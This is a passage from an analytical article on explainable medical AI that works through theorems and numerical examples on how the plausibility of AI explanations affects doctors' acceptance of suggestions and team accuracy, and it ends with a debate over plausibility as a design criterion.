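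The participants should rate some of the explanations too. The researchers could randomly ask for a rating before the final diagnosis on some X-rays, after it on others, and not at all on the rest. The last group is necessary because having to rate an explanation may make people read it more carefully. Each account predicts something different:

| Account | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Doctors who initially disagreed with the AI switch more often when the computer selects a more plausible explanation |
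| Common cause | Doctors rate the same explanation higher if they had already reached the AI's answer |
| Reverse causation | Ratings differ more between accepted and rejected suggestions when doctors give them after the decision than before it |

More than one account could be true, and the experiment would estimate the size of each effect. If persuasion were the only effect absent, plausibility ratings would still correlate with agreement, but the computer's choice of explanation would not affect whether people switched.

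The researchers would also have to watch for effects that carry over from one X-ray to the next. If an absurd explanation lowers a doctor's opinion of the AI, that doctor may reject the next suggestion however good its explanation is. This would make the four levels look more alike than they are. The researchers could adjust their analysis for the explanations each doctor had already seen, or give some doctors explanations from only one level.

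Detecting a dip in the curve would take a large study. If doctors switch in about 30% of disagreements, the study needs roughly 330 disagreements at each level for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 10 percentage points between two levels. With four levels and initial disagreement on 40% of the X-rays, that means 3,300 readings, or 66 doctors reading 50 X-rays each. Detecting a fall of 5 points would take four times as many readings. The real numbers would be higher, because this calculation leaves out the X-rays shown without AI and assumes that all readings are independent.

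Each doctor would have only about five disagreements at each level, far too few to draw individual curves. The researchers could compare trainees with specialists, or doctors who rate their own expertise highly with those who do not, but they would need enough disagreements to detect a fall in each group.

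## What a monotone relation implies for the accuracy of people assisted by AI

If acceptance rises with plausibility, more plausible explanations will lead people to accept more right suggestions and more wrong ones. The effect on accuracy depends on the balance between the two. Jin, Li and Hamarneh analyse this balance in two theorems about complementary performance, where a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone:

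- **Theorem 1:** if the plausibility of explanations is independent of whether the AI is right, complementary performance is impossible.
- **Theorem 2:** if acceptance never falls as plausibility rises, complementary performance is possible when people accept right suggestions sufficiently more often than wrong ones.

The May 2025 version of their paper still contains both.

### From acceptance to accuracy

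Let H be the person's accuracy without the AI and M the AI's accuracy. The person accepts a share c of the AI's correct suggestions and a share w of its wrong ones. They give the AI's answer when they accept its suggestion and their own when they reject it.

| What the person does | Probability | Chance that the final answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right suggestion | M·c | 1 |
| Accepts a wrong suggestion | (1 − M)·w | 0 |
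| Rejects a right suggestion | M(1 − c) | H |
| Rejects a wrong suggestion | (1 − M)(1 − w) | H |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives the accuracy of the team:

M·c + H·[M(1 − c) + (1 − M)(1 − w)]

Theorem 1 follows from this formula. If plausibility is unrelated to correctness and acceptance depends only on plausibility, people accept right and wrong suggestions at the same rate, so c = w. Team accuracy is then c·M + (1 − c)·H, a weighted average of the two individual accuracies, so it can't exceed the higher one.

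The neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours were right 82.5% of the time on their own, and their AI was right 88% of the time. If such doctors accepted 90% of all suggestions, right or wrong, the team would be right 87.45% of the time, slightly below the AI alone. If they accepted 95% of right suggestions and 60% of wrong ones, the team would reach 91.2%.

Counting cases makes it easier to see where the improvement comes from. If the doctors' errors are unrelated to the AI's, 1,000 scans divide on average like this:

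- Both are right on 726.
- Only the AI is right on 154.
- Only the doctor is right on 99.
- Neither is right on 21.

Accepting or rejecting a suggestion changes the team's accuracy only in the 154 cases and the 99 cases. Let k = 99 / 154 = 0.64, which is also the doctor's odds of being right divided by the AI's. For the team to do better than the doctor alone, accepting suggestions must gain more correct answers in the 154 cases than it loses in the 99, which requires c > k·w. For the team to do better than the AI alone, rejecting suggestions must lose fewer correct answers in the 154 cases than it gains in the 99, which requires 1 − c < k(1 − w). Theorem 2 contains the same two conditions in a different form. When the AI is more accurate than the person, as here, the second condition is harder to meet.

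| Right suggestions accepted (c) | Wrong suggestions accepted (w) | Team accuracy | Better than the doctor (82.5%)? | Better than the AI (88%)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 91.2% | Yes | Yes |
| 90% | 90% | 87.45% | Yes | No |
| 70% | 60% | 87.3% | Yes | No |
| 50% | 80% | 82.3% | No | No |

In the third row, the doctors accept right suggestions more often than wrong ones, but the team is still less accurate than the AI. The real neurosurgeons were in a similar position after seeing the AI's grade but not its heatmap. They switched to the AI's answer in 38% of disagreements when it was right and 16% when it was wrong. Using these rates for c and w gives a team accuracy of 86.8%, close to the 87.7% the survey measured. They kept their own answer in 62% of the cases where only the AI was right. The second condition allows at most 54%, so to beat the AI they needed to accept more right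 suggestions, even though they were already fairly good at rejecting wrong ones.

Complementary performance is harder to achieve with a more accurate AI. If doctors accept 60% of wrong suggestions, c must be above 74% when the AI is 88% accurate, above 90% when it is 95% accurate, and above 96% when it is 98% accurate.

If the doctor is never right where the AI is wrong, k is zero and the team can't beat the AI. Jin, Li and Hamarneh make this point with a lemma adapted from Donahue and colleagues, under which complementary performance is impossible if one side "always dominates" the other on every case. The lemma holds if dominating means being right whenever the other side is, but not if it only means having better odds. If the AI had an 88% chance of being right on each scan and the doctor an 82.5% chance, the team could still reach 91.2%.

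### When people know where they are likely to be wrong

The formula uses the same accuracy, H, for doctors who reject a suggestion, whether the AI was right or wrong. In the glioma survey, the doctors' accuracy without help was about 86% on the 22 scans that the AI got right but only about 55% on the three it got wrong. The same cases are often hard for both people and AI systems, which leaves fewer cases where only the person is right. If doctors accepted 95% of right suggestions and 60% of wrong ones, team accuracy would be 90.0% with these two figures, instead of 91.2% with a single H.

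More seriously, the formula also assumes that people are no more likely to accept a suggestion when their own answer is wrong. Suppose the explanations look plausible on exactly the 175 scans in 1,000 that the doctor would get wrong, perhaps because the doctor has no firm opinion to compare them with. The AI is right on 154 of those 175 scans, or 88%, and on 726 of the other 825, also 88%. Plausibility is therefore independent of whether the AI is right, as Theorem 1 requires. If the doctor accepts every plausible suggestion and rejects every implausible one, the team is right on 825 + 154 = 979 scans. Theorem 1 rules out this accuracy of 97.9%, which is well above the doctor's 82.5% and the AI's 88%.

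The theorem as stated is therefore false. Its proof needs the assumption that people who reject a suggestion are no more accurate than usual, but in this example they are always right when they reject.

People don't know exactly when they are wrong, but the formula can underestimate team accuracy even if they are only more likely to accept suggestions when they are wrong. Suppose doctors accept 80% of suggestions when their own answer is wrong and 20% when it is right, whatever the AI says. They then accept about 30% of the AI's right suggestions and 30% of its wrong ones. The formula gives a team accuracy of 84.2%, but the team would actually be right 92.8% of the time.

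There is good evidence that people have some of this ability. Before they saw any explanation, the neurosurgeons switched to the AI's grade in 38% of disagreements when the AI was right and 16% when it was wrong. Because there were only two possible grades, the AI was right whenever a doctor who disagreed with it was wrong, so the doctors switched more often when they had made a mistake. This conflicts with another of Jin, Li and Hamarneh's lemmas, which assumes that if people have no information about how the AI reached its answer, their acceptance is independent of whether it is right. That assumption can fail because doctors can know that a scan is difficult without knowing anything about the AI.

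The June 2024 version of the paper acknowledges that the model is a simplification. A real user may weigh the AI's answer as a second opinion instead of choosing between it and their own. The formula also leaves out the possibility that an explanation could lead a doctor to a diagnosis that neither the doctor nor the AI had suggested.

### Where monotonicity enters

The formula and the two conditions contain only the average acceptance rates c and w, so they hold for an acceptance curve of any shape. The monotone assumption matters when someone wants to infer these rates from plausibility.

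In a corollary to Theorem 2, Jin, Li and Hamarneh conclude that complementary performance requires c to be greater than w, which is correct under their model. They add that right suggestions must "accordingly" have more plausible explanations on average than wrong ones, but this doesn't follow from a monotone curve.

Suppose doctors accept 23% of suggestions when they rate the explanation 3 out of 10, 95% when they rate it 6, and 97% when they rate it 10, so that acceptance always rises with the rating. Suppose also that every correct suggestion has an explanation rated 6, while half of the incorrect ones have explanations rated 3 and the other half have explanations rated 10.

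| | Average plausibility | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions | 6 | 95% |
| Wrong suggestions | 6.5 | (23% + 97%) / 2 = 60% |

The team's accuracy is 91.2%, as before, even though wrong suggestions have more plausible explanations on average. Acceptance rises mostly between plausibility 3 and 6, so very plausible explanations lead doctors to accept few additional wrong suggestions, and implausible ones lead them to reject most of the wrong suggestions they accompany.

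If the two sets of explanations are swapped, those for right suggestions are more plausible on average (6.5 against 6), but doctors accept only 60% of the right suggestions and 95% of the wrong ones. Team accuracy falls to 82.3%, slightly below the doctors' accuracy without help. A designer who checked only whether right suggestions had more plausible explanations on average would approve this system and might reject the more accurate one.

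The corollary would hold if acceptance rose in a straight line with plausibility, because average acceptance would then depend only on average plausibility. For other monotone curves, designers need to compare the full distributions of ratings for right and wrong suggestions. If right suggestions are at least as likely as wrong ones to have explanations rated above 1, above 2, and so on up the scale, a monotone curve guarantees that people accept right suggestions at least as often as wrong ones. This can fail if the curve has a dip. If people accept fewer suggestions at a rating of 10 than at 8, moving the explanations of right suggestions from 8 to 10 would lower c.

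### Whether plausibility tracks correctness

Jin, Li and Hamarneh tested their conditions on simulated teams that each answered 2,000 questions with ten possible answers. They drew plausibility scores from distributions centred between 0 and 3 when the AI was right and between −3 and 0 when it was wrong. The simulated person accepted 50% of suggestions at a score of 0, 88% at a score of 2 and 12% at a score of −2. Teams achieved complementary performance where Theorem 2 predicts it, but not in other runs where plausibility was unrelated to correctness.

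The simulation confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about real explanations or real people, because the researchers built in the rising acceptance curve and the link between plausibility and correctness. In a printed sample of ten cases, the team gets every answer right, but all nine right suggestions have positive scores and the one wrong suggestion has a negative score.

The real explanations were heatmaps from 16 methods, applied to five models that grade brain tumours from MRI scans. The models differed only in their random starting points and were about 89% accurate. With 74 test scans per model, each method produced 370 heatmaps. The plausibility score was computed, without human ratings, as the share of highlighted features that fell inside the tumour outline in the dataset.

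A misleading explanation is a plausible explanation of a wrong suggestion. In this analysis, a heatmap counted as misleading if its plausibility score exceeded the model's probability for the correct grade by more than 0.75, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a heatmap with 90% of its highlights inside the tumour would count if the model gave the correct grade a probability of 10%. Across the 16 methods, those with higher average plausibility tended to produce a larger share of misleading explanations (rank correlation 0.84, p = 4.7 × 10⁻⁵).

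This strong correlation follows almost directly from how misleading explanations are defined. All 16 methods explained the same predictions, so only differences in their plausibility scores could change the number of misleading explanations. A heatmap counts as misleading only if its score is above 0.75 and the model's prediction was wrong. The model was wrong in about 39 of the 370 cases, and a method that moves more colour inside the tumour on every scan will usually push more of those 39 over the threshold. It will also make the explanations of the 331 or so correct predictions more plausible, but the analysis does not count those.

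Researchers need to compare the distribution of plausibility scores for right and wrong predictions within each method to find out whether plausibility tracks correctness. Two methods could produce the same number of misleading explanations, even if one method's explanations scored high for nearly all the right predictions and the other's for only half of them. A doctor would learn much more from the plausibility of the first method's heatmaps.

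The score probably also limits how well plausibility can track correctness here, because a heatmap that covers the tumour scores well whichever grade the model predicts.

The June 2024 version also compares the brain task with a knee-scan task, on which the models were only about 70% accurate. The 12 methods tested on both produced more plausible heatmaps for the brain task. Jin, Li and Hamarneh suggest that this may be because the knee task was harder and its models were worse. If so, plausibility would give some information about a model's overall accuracy. But the size of the annotated area could also explain the difference, since highlights are more likely to land inside a large outline than a small one. The methods' plausibility on one task correlated only moderately with their plausibility on the other, so a method that produces plausible heatmaps for tumours may not do so for other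 tasks.

Human ratings provide little more evidence. The neurosurgeons gave below-average ratings to the heatmaps for two of the AI's three mistakes. Such low ratings could be a useful warning, but two scans are far too few to establish a pattern. With chest X-rays, as described earlier, the link between plausibility and correctness varied by hospital.

### When more acceptance helps

Even if plausibility carries no information about correctness, raising it can improve team accuracy. If acceptance of both right and wrong suggestions rises by d percentage points, team accuracy changes by d × (M − H), where M is the AI's accuracy and H is the person's. Team accuracy therefore rises if the AI is more accurate than the person and falls if it is less accurate.

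The study of used-car prices by Mishra and colleagues comes close to this situation, because explanations made people follow the AI more, and the increase was not detectably different for correct and incorrect advice. The AI was right 75% of the time, so if the increase really was equal, the formula implies that explanations would help people who would be right less often than that alone and harm those who would do better. But the increases may have differed by an amount too small to detect. People may also have followed correct advice more often even without explanations, and an equal increase would preserve that advantage.

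Jin, Li and Hamarneh warn of a similar case. An AI is right 90% of the time, and designers choose a more plausible explanation method that makes doctors accept 5% more suggestions. One in ten of the extra acceptances will be wrong, so doctors accept wrong suggestions in another 0.5% of cases.

The example leaves out the 4.5% of cases where the doctors newly accept a right suggestion. Suppose the doctors are right 80% of the time on their own and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. They would otherwise have been wrong in 20% of those cases, so they gain 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. In the 0.5% of cases where they newly accept a wrong suggestion, they would otherwise have been right 80% of the time, so they lose 0.4 points. The more plausible method therefore raises their accuracy by 0.5 points. For doctors who are right 95% of the time on their own, the same change would lower accuracy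 by 0.25 points.

More plausible explanations can also stop improving team accuracy and start to reduce it. Suppose the explanations from the neurosurgeons' AI already lead doctors to accept 95% of right suggestions and 60% of wrong ones. Making every explanation more plausible might raise these figures to 100% and 90%. Acceptance of right suggestions has almost no room to grow, so most of the increase is in wrong ones, and team accuracy falls from 91.2% to 89.0%. A monotone curve matters most for safety in this situation, because acceptance of wrong suggestions will not start to fall on its own as their explanations become more convincing.

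Some explanations would still mislead people even if every explanation were honest. A valid argument can reach a wrong conclusion from a plausible but false premise, although Jin, Li and Hamarneh write that plausible reasons for a wrong conclusion are always logically invalid. Medical evidence is also rarely conclusive. A hazy patch on an X-ray is a good reason to suspect pneumonia, but some patients with such a patch don't have it.

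The June 2024 version proposes telling users how often misleading explanations occur, just as developers report error rates. It also suggests showing the AI's second most likely answer with its own explanation, so that users can compare the two. Showing a second answer would need testing, since it could reduce acceptance of correct suggestions too. In Palta and colleagues' study of everyday questions, reading arguments on both sides lowered people's ratings of correct answers much more than those of incorrect ones.

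### Should designers aim for plausibility?

In June 2024, Jin, Li and Hamarneh wrote that they did "not recommend" plausibility as a criterion for explanations. By May 2025 they were calling on researchers to stop using it to evaluate or optimise explanation methods. This would be a large change, because plausibility was the most used criterion in the review they cite, by Nauta and colleagues. Of the 181 papers in that review that quantitatively tested a new method, 62 measured its plausibility.

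Their main argument is that explanations should help people notice an AI system's mistakes and the shortcuts it has learned. They compare explanations to a red team, a group that a software company asks to attack its own product. A company that rewarded its red team for favourable reports would learn little about the product's weaknesses. Similarly, choosing the explanation method whose output looks most reasonable favours methods that hide a model's unreasonable behaviour.

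*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argued earlier, on ethical grounds, against pursuing plausibility. People who ask for an explanation want to understand how the AI decided, not to be persuaded that the decision was right, even when it was. Designing explanations to be plausible therefore serves a different goal from the user's.

Others want to keep plausibility as one criterion among several. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that people need plausible explanations to understand what they are told. Dembinsky and colleagues include plausibility in their framework partly because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. They apply it to a method's behaviour as well as to single explanations. For example, people expect different inputs to produce different explanations. A method that fails this test may well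 be faulty, so the test is useful to designers.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh reject the claim that understanding requires plausibility. In their example, an AI that tells bees from flies highlights parts of the insect that people would not have chosen. The highlights alone are confusing, but adding text that describes the highlighted features makes the explanation understandable without changing its plausibility score. This is a good objection to scores based on overlap with human markings, but a weaker one to plausibility as people judge it, because someone who reads the text may well find the whole explanation more convincing.

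Users may also want something other than an accurate account of the model. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that the users it studied never asked how the algorithm worked and preferred concrete examples and explanations tied to the context of care. It suggests they may benefit more from explanations that fit their situation than from exhaustive technical detail. One AI expert it quotes warned that a false explanation could be especially dangerous in critical medical uses. A doctor may well not care how a network combines pixels, but still needs to know whether it relied on the lung or a scanner label.

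*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) takes a middle position, treating both plausibility and faithfulness as desirable and warning that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can deceive. However, it defines plausibility as how well an explanation matches the user's understanding of the model, rather than of the task, as is usual. A doctor who knows that an X-ray model relies on scanner labels would find an explanation that highlights a label plausible in this sense, even though the label would be an absurd reason to diagnose pneumonia.

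The two camps disagree less than the call to stop suggests. Jin, Li and Hamarneh still want researchers to measure plausibility, but to find out whether explanations help people tell right suggestions from wrong ones. They also accept training a model to rely on features that experts consider relevant, because this changes how the model decides. They object to leaving the model unchanged and choosing the explanation method that makes its decisions look most sensible.

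The theorems support this narrower position better than a complete ban. Team accuracy depends on c and w, and a method's average plausibility determines neither. A designer choosing between two methods could show each to similar users, with a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, and measure how often they switch when the suggestion is right and when it is wrong. Suppose one method leads doctors to accept 95% of right suggestions and 60% of wrong ones, and a more plausible method leads them to accept 98% of right suggestions and 90% of wrong ones. If the doctors and their AI were as accurate as the neurosurgeons and theirs, team accuracy would be 91.2% with the first method and 88.7% with the second.

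Designers could make explanations plausible only when the AI is right if the system could detect its own errors, but such a system would do better to correct or withhold its wrong answers. A faithful explanation can still expose an error that the system has not detected, if the model relied on something that a doctor can see is irrelevant. It won't expose the error if the model relied on the right patch of lung but still gave the wrong answer.
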